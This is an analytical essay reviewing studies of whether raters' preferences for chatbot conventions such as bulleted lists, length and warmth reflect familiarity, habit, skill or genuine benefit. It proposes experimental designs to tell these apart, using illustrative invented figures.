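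The researchers' method also made agreement likely. People saw their own words, and few would disown a request for honest and polite answers. It would have been useful to show some of them another person's statement for comparison. If they had endorsed it almost as often, we could attribute the 92% mainly to most people wanting similar things from an assistant.

People often discover their standards only by judging answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), developers changed their criteria while grading language model outputs, because the outputs showed them problems they had not thought of. The researchers call this criteria drift. Standards that people write down before seeing many answers will leave out the criteria they discover only by judging. PRISM's raters also rewarded features, such as length, that their stated priorities did not predict.

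People can score the same idea differently over time without changing how they weigh its qualities. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate a set of research ideas twice, usually about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared both times without the participants being told. The weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity in their overall judgments did not change detectably, but their scores for the repeated idea did, often by a lot. Someone's score would have to change by more than 4 points out of 10 before one could be confident that their opinion had really changed.

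The average score for that idea rose by 0.44 points, although this could be chance. So judging similar things again does not always make people harsher. But three weeks is a short time, and the participants had little reason to raise their standards, because they saw only six AI-written ideas in each round and most participants rated these below the human one.

PRISM-X includes some concrete judgments from both 2023 and 2025, but not of the same answers. In 2025 the returning raters wrote a prompt, read four answers without knowing which model had produced which, and chose the best. They picked the original Llama 3.1 8B 22.0% of the time, a version that Kirk and colleagues had retrained on everyone's 2023 ratings 28.5% of the time, and a retrained version that also took the rater's own past ratings into account 31.8% of the time. The rest of their choices went to a fourth model, which had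 a description of the rater in its instructions.

The traits these people rewarded in 2023 therefore still appealed to them after their chatbot use had multiplied. Part of the appeal was the greater length of the retrained models' responses, which people also rewarded in 2025. This fits the steady relative verdicts on Arena and counts against the idea that heavy use had turned raters against traits they once liked. Their tastes may still have changed, because a model trained on 2025 ratings might have beaten both retrained models, and the researchers did not train one.

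## Whether heavy users like assistant style more than others do

If reading chatbot answers changes people's taste, heavy and light users should judge the same answers differently. The familiarity view predicts that heavy users will favour assistant conventions more than light users do, while the wear-out view predicts they will favour them less. A good test needs a measure of how much each rater uses chatbots, and raters who don't know who or what wrote the text. Most of the relevant studies have only one of these.

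### Experience with chatbots in the PRISM ratings

Before rating any answers in late 2023, PRISM participants said how familiar they were with language models. About 28% were very familiar, 61% somewhat familiar and 10% not familiar at all. Chen and colleagues used the participants' ratings of the answers to examine whether experience changes how well people's stated priorities match what they reward, since someone who has read many chatbot answers might know their own taste better. They had planned a hypothesis about experience but treated the analysis as exploratory.

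The study measured the match by checking whether people who called a quality important also gave more weight to the text feature used to measure it, such as cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people gave the feature only 0.09 more rating points for each standard deviation of importance. This figure was 0.26 points lower for people very familiar with chatbots than for those unfamiliar with them, and 0.08 lower for weekly users than for less frequent ones. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Stated priorities barely matched the measured features for anyone, so there was little match for experience to strengthen.

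We can't tell from that analysis whether experienced users liked lists or length more than others did. A statistical model in the same study gives more relevant evidence. Chen and colleagues used it to predict which of two answers a person had rated higher, based on features such as length and formatting. The model was right 65.8% of the time when it gave everyone the same tastes. Its accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points when tastes could vary with demographics and AI experience. If heavy users had shared a strong taste for lists, letting tastes vary should have improved the predictions. But the test combined experience with demographic details, and each added detail gives a model another chance to fit noise, so it could have missed a modest effect.

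Tastes differed between people. The reward for longer answers averaged 5.6 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4 across people. The reward for lists and headings averaged 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0. If these tastes follow a bell curve, about one person in ten preferred shorter answers and one in six preferred fewer lists and headings. Chatbot use might explain some of this variation, but few participants were daily users in 2023.

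*How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) studied style more directly, but all ten participants used chatbots daily, so there were no light users for comparison. The participants, all British adults, used sliders to adjust nine aspects of a chatbot's answer, including its friendliness, vocabulary and use of figurative language, until they liked it. Those who trusted language models more preferred plainer, less interactive answers with more verbs in the active voice. However, 162 usable choices from ten people are weak evidence.

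Chevi and colleagues analysed three public collections of votes and found that voters preferred different styles in each. Richer information raised an answer's odds of winning by 89% in one collection of Arena votes and by 68% in another, but had no reliable effect in the third, MultiPref. Friendliness helped in only one. The collections contain no information about voters' habits, so chatbot use is just one of many possible reasons for the differences.

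### Whether heavy users notice the style

People who edit AI text for a living can be very good at recognising it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read articles and decide whether a person or a model wrote each one. The human articles came from American newspapers and magazines. A model wrote a counterpart to each, with the same headline and about the same length.

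Four of the freelancers either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

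Russell and colleagues began with five people, one of whom edited AI text every day and was nearly perfect at spotting it. They then looked for four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did similarly well, so one gifted reader can't explain the result. But the skill seems to come from working on AI prose, since people who used models for other purposes didn't have it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and tax advice every day may be no better at spotting AI text than someone who has never used one.

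The readers' skill at spotting AI-written articles also depended on the model. One of the five, who relied heavily on typical AI words and had never used Claude, caught only 80% of Claude's articles and mistook 30% of the human articles in that batch for AI writing. Another took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model that used both.

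The five readers mentioned vocabulary in about half of their explanations and predictable sentence patterns in about a third. They commented on originality in about a quarter, often calling the AI articles safe, unsurprising or boring. This suggests that people who notice the style may also dislike it, but the readers were explaining their guesses about authorship, and Russell and colleagues did not ask which article they would rather have read.

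In a study of literary translation, however, frequent AI users were no better than other readers at recognizing the AI version. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 avid readers to compare two English translations, each about 8,000 words long, of the opening of a recent French, Polish or Japanese novel. A professional wrote one, and a set of AI agents drafted the other in pieces, then reviewed and revised it. Readers identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons, about what they would have achieved by guessing at random. Of the 20 guesses they called very or extremely confident, 8 were wrong. Some readers relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that it overuses em dashes or avoids swearing.

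Differences between the two studies could explain their apparently conflicting results. A translation has to follow a novelist's plot, dialogue and imagery, so a model has less room for its own habits than when it writes an article from a headline. The translation system also used newer models and corrected its own drafts. Readers in the translation study used AI in many different ways, whereas Russell and colleagues had looked for people who worked on AI prose. With 15 readers, Ferstler and colleagues could have missed a moderate advantage for frequent users, though probably not one as large as in the article study.

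Recognition weakens the mere-exposure effect. Casual users read a lot of assistant text without studying it, so their tastes may change more easily than those of editors who can identify such text at a glance.

### Whether noticing goes with liking

Readers can dislike AI text without recognising it. Ferstler and colleagues found that readers wanted to continue with the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When the same readers compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they chose the human version 522 times out of 772, mostly saying it was smoother, clearer or more natural. The AI version was also less even, with more passages in which readers marked a lot of the wording as poor.

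In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human translation, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the AI one. Suspecting a machine may have spoiled their enjoyment, or they may have assumed that the better text must be human. The order of the questions doesn't separate these explanations, because readers guessed the origin of each translation straight after reading it, before they compared the two. In the earlier experiment with pairs of human and AI texts, people also tended to think a human had written the more readable one.

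People can also choose AI text while holding a low opinion of it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) took paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5 polish them, using prompts that colleagues used for their own writing. Twenty researchers in natural language processing, who are presumably well acquainted with chatbots, then compared the two versions of 200 paragraphs. On a scale from −2 to 2, they leaned towards the polished version by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement, but by only 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, and the trustworthiness result could be chance. Some raters clearly found the human versions more trustworthy and authentic.

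Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the raters afterwards and heard generally negative views of AI writing. These five thought they could often tell which version a model had revised, from clues such as uniform sentence lengths or bulleted lists, though they weren't sure. Their views contrast with the whole group's choices, but they were only a quarter of the raters, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone personally chose the writing they claimed to dislike. Still, it is a reason not to infer from people's complaints about AI prose how they would vote on Arena, where the models' names are hidden.

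### Readers whose standards come from books

Raters also learn what good writing is from sources other than chatbots. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes with 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, where Sehgal and colleagues found that most workers use ChatGPT every week. Everyone read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words that imitated a famous author, one by a trained writer and the other by ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They chose the better-written excerpt, and the one closer to the author's style, without knowing who had written which.

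When the models had only the instructions and examples that the human writers also received, the odds ratio for quality was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. A ratio below 1 favours the human writers. These numbers exaggerate how lopsided the choices were, because the ratio divides the odds of picking an AI excerpt by the odds of picking a human one. If the AI excerpt wins a share $p$ of the pairs, then

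$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means the AI excerpt won about 27% of pairs, and a ratio of 1.82 means it won about 57%. The table converts every ratio into the share of pairs the AI excerpt won. The second row is for a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had trained further on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

| Version of the AI | Quality, trained readers | Quality, general readers | Style, trained readers | Style, general readers |
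|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples only | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

The first row fits the idea that standards come from what people read. Creative-writing graduates, who have spent years reading literary prose and learning to avoid cliché, rejected the models' usual style. They also agreed with one another on quality far more than general readers did (0.41 versus 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). General readers mildly preferred AI prose. Frequent chatbot users would do the same if familiarity shapes taste, but so would people who simply like clear, conventional writing. The comparison is between levels of literary training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of chatbot use.

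The trained readers seem to have disliked AI writing when they noticed it. The more confidently a detection program labelled an excerpt as AI writing, the less often they picked it, while general readers' choices hardly changed. After the AI's extra training, the program flagged only 3% of its excerpts instead of 97%, and the trained readers now slightly preferred them. They had apparently objected to the usual AI style, since they accepted AI writing without it. Chakrabarty and colleagues could attribute only about 16% of the link between detectability and dislike to measurable habits of style, mainly clichés, so the extra training may have improved the excerpts in other ways too. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own, and may have recognised their profession's standards in them.

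Findeis and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind between experts and non-experts. Both groups rewarded wordy answers, but experts did so less. Two raters who use chatbots equally often may therefore judge very differently because of what else they read.

### Why comparing users can't show what use does

If a better study did find that heavy users like the conventions more, heavy use might have given them that taste, or people who already liked the conventions might have become heavy users. People choose how often to use ChatGPT, and those who enjoy its answers have more reason to come back.

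Daily chatbot users could be much more likely than other people to like bulleted lists even if chatbot use has changed nobody's mind. In a group of 100 people, for example, 50 might like lists before they ever see a chatbot. If 30 of those 50 become daily users, and only 10 of the other 50 do, then 75% of daily users will like lists, compared with 33% of everyone else.

Now suppose that daily use also makes people tire of lists, and that 10 of the 30 daily users who liked lists no longer do. Half of the daily users still like lists, compared with 33% of the others, so a survey would show that heavy users like lists more, even though use made them like lists less. If 17 of the 30 had tired of lists, the two groups would look almost the same. This is another reason to be cautious about the lack of an effect of experience in PRISM, since opposite effects of selection and use could nearly cancel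 out.

Selection can also work the other way. Some heavy users, such as freelancers who edit AI text or office workers whose employers require an assistant, may use chatbots only because their work calls for it. These users could like the style less than others do from the start. Age, education and occupation also influence both how much people use chatbots and which writing style they prefer. Researchers can adjust for the traits a survey records, but not for unrecorded preferences such as a fondness for tidy lists.

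In the survey that Kirk and colleagues gave participants before their month-long trial, a third said they had used AI in the previous year for company, social interaction or emotional support. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have done so. Heavy use may have led them to turn to chatbots for company, but it is just as plausible that people who enjoy a chatbot's company use chatbots more.

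### What happened when researchers assigned the style

Kirk and colleagues avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning how warm each person's chatbot would be. To vary the warmth, they found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted a chosen amount of it, called the dose, while the model wrote. A dose of 0 left the model unchanged, +1 made it warmest and −1 coldest. Participants could have talked the model out of a simpler method, such as an instruction to "be friendly". In a preliminary test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, and the model's writing stayed coherent.

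Alongside the month-long trial, the researchers ran a second one in which 1,506 people from the same pool talked to one version of the model once and returned a month later for a final survey. The two trials included 3,534 people in total. Within each trial, the researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. Almost nine in ten people finished.

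Averaged over the month, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones and 5.4 points more likeable. Since nobody had chosen their version, people's existing tastes can't explain these gaps. The engagement gap shrank over the month, and so did the effect of topic. After the first session, people who discussed personal matters liked the chatbot 3.9 points more than those who discussed politics, but this gap shrank by about 0.2 points with each session. So people may have been losing interest in several kinds of novelty, not just warmth. Whether the model remembered earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

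Kirk and colleagues distinguished liking, the pleasure of using something, from wanting, the urge to keep using it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes want a thing more while enjoying it less, as with some addictions. The researchers measured liking by people's ratings after each conversation, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. This sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It grew over the month, while people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. The warm versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although four weeks of conversation did not discernibly benefit their psychological or social health.

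If liking and wanting can differ in this way, a study could find that the heaviest users give the lowest ratings. It would be wrong to conclude from this that they would be happier without the chatbot, or that they would use it less if its manner changed.

The trials are much more informative about tone than about format. They are relevant to ordinary assistants because those assistants have been getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, well within the range they tested. But the researchers did not deliberately vary headings, lists, length or hedges, and no one in the trials learned to expect bulleted answers by using a chatbot that always gave them.

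The assigned exposure was also small. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, less than someone who uses an assistant for an hour each working day spends in a week. Many participants had used AI before, so the trial added only a few hours to their earlier use.

After each conversation, people also rated only the version they knew, without comparing it to another. People who spent a month with a cold chatbot came to like it more, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they would then have chosen its answers over a warm chatbot's.

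## How habit could be told apart from genuine preference

Kirk and colleagues found that people who spent a month with a cold chatbot liked it more by the end. These users may have become used to its manner, or they may have discovered that short, formal answers suit them. Either would raise their ratings, so to tell the two apart, researchers have to decide what would make a preference genuine and then collect more informative data than ratings.

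### Three tests that can disagree

A rater's preference for the assistant conventions could count as genuine on any of three grounds. It might last after the rater gets used to an alternative, as when someone uses a plain-prose assistant for weeks and still picks the bulleted answer. The rater might prefer the conventions because they help, for example by making facts faster to find or mistakes less likely. Or the rater might still endorse the preference after considering where it came from and what it does.

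Suppose a student studies for a biology exam with an assistant and likes its bulleted explanations. A researcher switches her to plain prose for two weeks, then lets her choose, and she goes back to bullets. But she scores 60% on quizzes after reading bulleted explanations and 70% after reading prose, perhaps because the prose explains how one step causes the next. When she sees the scores, she says she would rather study from prose. Her preference for bullets lasted through two weeks of prose, but it doesn't help her learn and she doesn't endorse it.

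The same student likes a cheerful tone when she asks for film recommendations. She hardly notices when it disappears for two weeks, and it never led her to better films. If someone asked whether she wanted it back, she might still say yes, because she enjoys it and it has no downside for her.

Whether people endorse a preference depends on what they know. Before the quizzes, the student would have defended her bullet points, and most people can find a reason for what they already do. Asking raters to reflect is therefore most useful after they have tried the alternative and seen the results.

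*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts with whether a rater has any preference at all. It draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. In this account, genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time, survive rewording of the question, predict behavior and fit with related attitudes. The student's taste for bullets would probably meet all four conditions, as would any settled habit. These checks can identify raters who are guessing, but they can't show that a stable preference is more than a habit.

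### When a learned taste is a skill

Even if exposure caused a preference, the preference need not be a mistake. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) discuss Alfred Marshall's observation that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Marshall thought the listener's tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker argue that the listener has instead built up "consumption capital", a skill at appreciating music, so each hour of listening produces more appreciation than before. This in effect lowers the price of enjoying music, so people consume more of it, as they would of anything that became cheaper.

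A regular chatbot user is similarly practiced at finding things in the usual layout. Suppose they need 20 seconds to find the cooling step in the bulleted answer about rice and 30 seconds in the plain one, while a newcomer needs 30 seconds with either. The regular user is right to pick the bulleted answer, even though it is better for them only because of practice.

A skill gained through habitual chatbot use feels the same to a rater as processing fluency, but the skill actually makes the rater faster or more accurate. The rater would choose the same response either way, so a researcher has to measure speed or errors to tell the two apart.

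A rater who has become skilled at using a familiar format has good reason to choose it now, but that skill doesn't justify making the format the convention. Suppose two months of practice with plain answers would cut the time the rater needs for them to 15 seconds, making them faster than the familiar format. The rater's current preference would then reflect a real benefit, but it might change once they got used to plain answers.

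Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can directly prove their general thesis, that tastes are stable and much alike in everyone. An economist could defend it by describing almost any learned taste as a skill. They also allow for "harmful" addiction, in which consumption uses up a person's built-up capacity for enjoyment, so the same dose gives less pleasure later. A heroin user, for example, may take more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it. The warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues resemble this a little, since people enjoyed them less over the month but grew sadder at ending the conversations. However, the researchers set the amount of conversation, so the trial can't show whether people would have sought more.

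### Splitting a preference into parts

A simple formula shows what researchers would need to measure. Let a rater's utility, the value they place on an answer, be

$$U = q + \alpha c + \beta e c$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the content, and $c$ is 1 if the answer follows the convention and 0 if it is plain. The rater's exposure $e$ is, for simplicity, 1 for a regular chatbot user and 0 for someone who has never read an assistant's answer. The baseline taste for the convention is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the extra taste that goes with exposure.

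If a rater compares two versions of the same answer, $q$ is the same for both and cancels out. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of the rater picking the conventional version are then $\alpha + \beta e$. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of picking that version divided by the chance of not picking it.

Suppose unexposed raters pick the conventional version 58% of the time and exposed raters pick it 68% of the time. These figures are invented.

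$$\alpha = \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} = 0.32 \qquad \alpha + \beta = \ln\frac{0.68}{0.32} = 0.75$$

So $\beta$ is 0.43, meaning that about 43% of the exposed raters' taste for the convention is present without exposure and the other 57% is associated with it.

The calculation doesn't show that 57% of the preference is habit and the rest is genuine. The exposed raters' extra preference could be a skill. The baseline preference could come from years of reading textbooks and slides with headings, or from bold type catching the eye, which benefits the reader no more than habit does. If the raters chose how much to use chatbots, the 57% could also reflect the kind of person who uses them a lot.

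The result also depends on the comparison group having no exposure. If the "unexposed" raters had half as much exposure as the others, perhaps through emails and webpages, $\beta$ would be 0.86 and $\alpha$ would be −0.11. People with no exposure would pick the conventional version only 47% of the time, so the whole preference would come from exposure.

Exposed raters could also seem to prefer the convention more strongly than other raters only because they choose more consistently. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all raters' choices are equally random. If exposed raters had the same preferences as the others but a little under half as much randomness in their choices, they would also pick the conventional version 68% of the time. Researchers could check for this by adding pairs in which one answer is plainly better. If exposed raters also picked the better answer more reliably, part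 of their apparent preference for the convention would come from more consistent judgment.

### Following the same people over time

Economists faced the selection problem when they studied employment. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives two possible explanations for why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. One is that losing a job damages a person's prospects, which Heckman calls true state dependence. The other, which he calls spurious state dependence, is that the same people had poor prospects all along, so past unemployment predicts future unemployment without causing it.

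James Heckman explains the difference between preference and habit with urns of red and black balls. For raters, let drawing a red ball mean picking a bulleted answer. Suppose each person has a different mix of balls, and the mix never changes. Someone who has often drawn red probably has many red balls and will draw red again, although drawing has changed nothing. Now suppose everyone begins with the same mix, and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn. Here past choices cause later ones.

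A survey at one moment would not separate habit from genuine preference, because under either explanation some people would pick bulleted responses often and others seldom. If preferences are fixed, a person's rate of picking bullets stays level over the years, whereas if each pick makes another more likely, the rate changes with experience. Researchers must therefore follow the same people over time and compare each person with their own baseline.

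Heckman's other complication is an urn in which someone swaps a few balls at random after every draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, but the draws themselves have no effect on later ones. Raters' tastes could drift like this for reasons unconnected with chatbots, for example because offices have started writing everything as bullet points. In Heckman's data, past employment did affect the later employment of married women past their childbearing years. But methods that accounted poorly for differences between people greatly overstated the effect, and a comparison of heavy and light chatbot users could overstate the effect of chatbot use in the same way.

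Researchers could ask the PRISM raters who returned in 2025 to rescore the answers they scored in 2023, without seeing their old scores. They could then compare how the scores changed among people whose chatbot use had risen sharply and people whose use had hardly changed. Comparing each person with their earlier self would rule out fixed differences between people. It would not rule out changes in a person's life, such as a new job that led to both more chatbot use and a liking for tidy summaries.

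In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) found a way to separate the effects of past experience from those of present circumstances. They combined data on Americans' purchases of packaged goods with information on where the buyers had lived. Two neighbours can shop in the same stores at the same prices, so if one of them grew up elsewhere and buys different brands, her past is a likely reason. They concluded that experience forms brand preferences, which are highly persistent and explain 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

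People who change employers could serve the same purpose in studies of chatbots. Suppose two colleagues now use the same assistant, but one spent the previous two years at a company whose assistant wrote plain prose. If she still prefers plain answers a year later, her experience probably shaped that preference, since her employers chose the assistants. But she may have a good reason to prefer them, such as knowing how to work from plain prose, just as a migrant may keep buying her old brand because she knows how to cook with it.

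### Paying people to try the alternative

Researchers can also create the experience themselves. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) did this with search engines in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. It is similarly unclear whether people use Google because it is better or because they have never got to know another search engine. They recruited 2,354 people through Prolific, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google, and used a browser extension to record which search engine each person used.

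One group only had to actively choose a default search engine and was given help changing it. Just 1.2% of the Google users switched to Bing. Taken alone, this result suggests that people want Google.

Another group was offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of its Google users accepted. They then got the same free choice of search engine as the others, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. That is about 19% of the Google users who received the offer, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying Bing. Using Bing also raised people's opinion of its quality by 0.6 standard deviations. After trying Bing, many switchers no longer preferred Google, though two-thirds still did.

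Raters who pick the conventional answer are sincere, but like people who actively choose Google, they may prefer it because they have never worked with anything else. To test this, researchers could pay people to use a plain-prose assistant for two weeks and then ask them to choose between it and a conventional one.

The exit survey also shows a difficulty with this test. Among those who chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (people could give both reasons). Two weeks with an alternative can therefore inform people, replace their old habit with a new one, or do both. Allcott and colleagues describe the effect as learning, either about Bing's quality or about how to use it. Stigler and Becker call learning how to use something building capital.

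Running the experiment in both directions could reduce the difficulty. Some people used to conventional answers would spend two months with plain ones, while some used to plain answers would spend the same time with conventional ones. If both groups ended up preferring the same version, habit would be a poor explanation, since their recent habits would be opposite. If each group preferred what it had just been using, habit or format-specific skill would be the better explanation. Allcott and colleagues did something similar with Bing users. Spending time with Google barely changed their choices, so they had apparently judged it accurately beforehand.

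A third group in the search experiment shows why continued use is a bad measure of preference. Its members received $10 to change their default to Bing for two days. Two months later, 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. Of the people who stayed, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. Users who never change an assistant's style settings may also be inattentive.

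### Assigned exposure and a break

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

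People were randomly assigned a conversation partner, so their prior preferences can't explain the gap, but what they learned in those five minutes might. Those who had wanted a human but were assigned the AI came to see it as just as supportive as people who had chosen the AI had expected it to be.

People rated the AI above the human partner only if they had chosen an AI. Shi and colleagues had a language model score the AI's replies for empathy, and replies to people who had wanted an AI scored no differently from replies to people who had not. So a study that lets raters choose their assistant, as people do in ordinary use, will collect higher ratings for the same text.

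The later choice came straight after the conversation, so it may show only a passing mood. Some people may also have asked for the other partner in the hope of getting what they had missed. A 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day, addressed part of this. Their preferences for discussing personal matters moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal, which suggests that daily contact alone was not enough to cause the shift. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, though, so it had no unexposed group for comparison.

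To test the assistant conventions in this way, researchers would randomly assign people an assistant that follows a convention or one that doesn't, and let them use it for their own questions for a couple of months. Participants would then spend a few weeks with no assistant, or all with the same neutral one, before choosing blind between matched answers. Random assignment rules out selection, and the break rules out boredom, novelty and memory of recent answers. A preference that disappears during the break was a weak standard. One that lasts could be a durable habit or a skill, so the experiment also needs a measure of benefit.

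Shorter trials cost less to run. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people brought a personal problem to three styles of assistant (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) and then chose among them. The researchers labelled the assistants Models A, B and C and shuffled which label went with which style, so nobody could choose by reputation. But each conversation lasted only three turns, which gave people time to notice a style without learning how to work with it, so a trial like this favours whichever style they have already practised using.

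### Changing the form and nothing else

Any of these experiments must end with raters choosing between answers that differ only in form, which is the test Zilinskas and colleagues asked for.

The two answers about rice from earlier would not make a fair test, because they differ in length and tone as well as layout. Headings, bold labels and bullets are easier to isolate, because a program can remove them and leave almost every word in place. Hedges and refusals are harder to isolate. Removing "storage times can vary" changes what the answer claims, so a fair test would keep the warning and change only its form, for example by moving it from its own sentence into the one about timing.

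Raters should also say which version is better and, separately, whether each would be acceptable if it were the only answer they got. Arena's "both are bad" button merged these two questions. The invented figures below show how asking both would distinguish the explanations. The first row describes a group of raters before they use assistants regularly, and the other rows are possible results for the same group afterwards.

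| Raters | Pick the conventional version | Accept the conventional version | Accept the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before regular use | 58% | 85% | 85% |
| After, if they have got used to the convention | 68% | 85% | 75% |
| After, if their standards have risen | 58% | 75% | 75% |
| After, if they have tired of the convention | 48% | 75% | 85% |

How often raters find the plain version acceptable is especially informative, and ordinary feedback doesn't record it because users rarely see a plain version. People judge an answer partly by comparing it with others shown alongside it, so half of the raters should say whether one answer is acceptable before they see the other.

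### Judging the same answers again

Researchers could also save a few hundred answers, each in a conventional and a plain version, and slip them into raters' ordinary work every few months. If raters' verdicts on these answers change, the cause can't be a change in the answers.

Chen and colleagues showed that frozen models can serve a similar purpose, since using verdicts on other frozen pairs removed most of the drift from each model's own ratings. Saved answers would be stricter, because a frozen model writes something new for every prompt. Chen and colleagues also recommend that platforms record the date of every absolute verdict. Standards can also loosen, as in an online labour market they cite, where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work.

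Reference answers can show that raters have changed, but not why. They can also go out of date, as when an answer about tax rules becomes wrong. Raters may also remember the striking ones.

Raters will sometimes judge the same pair of answers differently even when their standards have not changed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

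| Strength of the original preference | Pairs judged again | Same answer preferred both times |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

Three days is too short for a change in exposure to matter, so this is a noise floor, the amount of change to expect even when exposure has no effect. If a researcher gave people plain answers for two months, asked them to repeat their choices, and found that a third had changed, that would not be evidence that the plain answers had changed their preferences.

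We can estimate how often a single choice reflects a rater's real leaning from how often repeated choices match. If a rater picks the answer they lean towards with probability $p$ each time, two choices match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, ignoring ties. If 68% match, $p$ is 0.8, so one choice in five goes against the rater's own leaning. For strong preferences $p$ is about 0.85, and for slight ones about 0.71. With only ten people, this difference could be due to chance.

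Raters' preferences about format are probably noisier than this. The researchers picked pairs that differed substantially in content, whereas raters would mostly have only slight preferences between versions of the same answer with and without bold type.

This kind of noise affects individuals more than averages. If equal numbers of raters change their minds in each direction, the group's share stays the same, so a researcher with enough raters can still detect a general shift. A study would need about 360 raters per group, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented gap between 58% and 68%. A 5-point gap would require about 1,500 per group.

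Repeated items can also show whose judgments to trust. In tests on two sets of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Harm is harder to judge than layout, though, and consistency is a limited guide. They point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be perfectly consistent while judging different qualities.

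### What happened when the reader used the answer

Researchers could check whether a preference tracks a benefit by testing what readers can do after reading an answer. They could ask people who had read one version of the rice answer how soon to freeze the rice, and time their replies. A week later, they could ask the same people whether it is safe to reheat the rice twice. They would also record how much each person liked their version, and compare regular chatbot users with newcomers.

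If regular users prefer the bulleted version and work faster with it, but newcomers do neither, regular users have probably learned to use the format through exposure. If regular users prefer it without doing any better, habit or enjoyment is more likely. If newcomers also do better with bullets, the format helps without practice. Short quizzes could miss some benefits, such as the confidence to attempt a repair. A format can also help readers find one fact but make an argument harder to understand.

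For real questions, the result of following an answer may only become clear after the reader acts. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate an answer just after a conversation about something like travel, shopping or homework. If the person later opens an email on the same subject with similar wording, BITE shows them the original conversation and asks whether they would rate it differently now.

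Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Clarity ratings changed in 29 cases and fell in all of them, lowering the average by three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Accuracy ratings mostly fell too.

The fall in clarity is interesting because assistants' conventional headings and bold labels are supposed to make an answer clear. One participant described a recipe that had looked useful until they tried to follow it and needed help from YouTube, although BITE had not recorded that conversation. Another completely trusted ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and told colleagues about it, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

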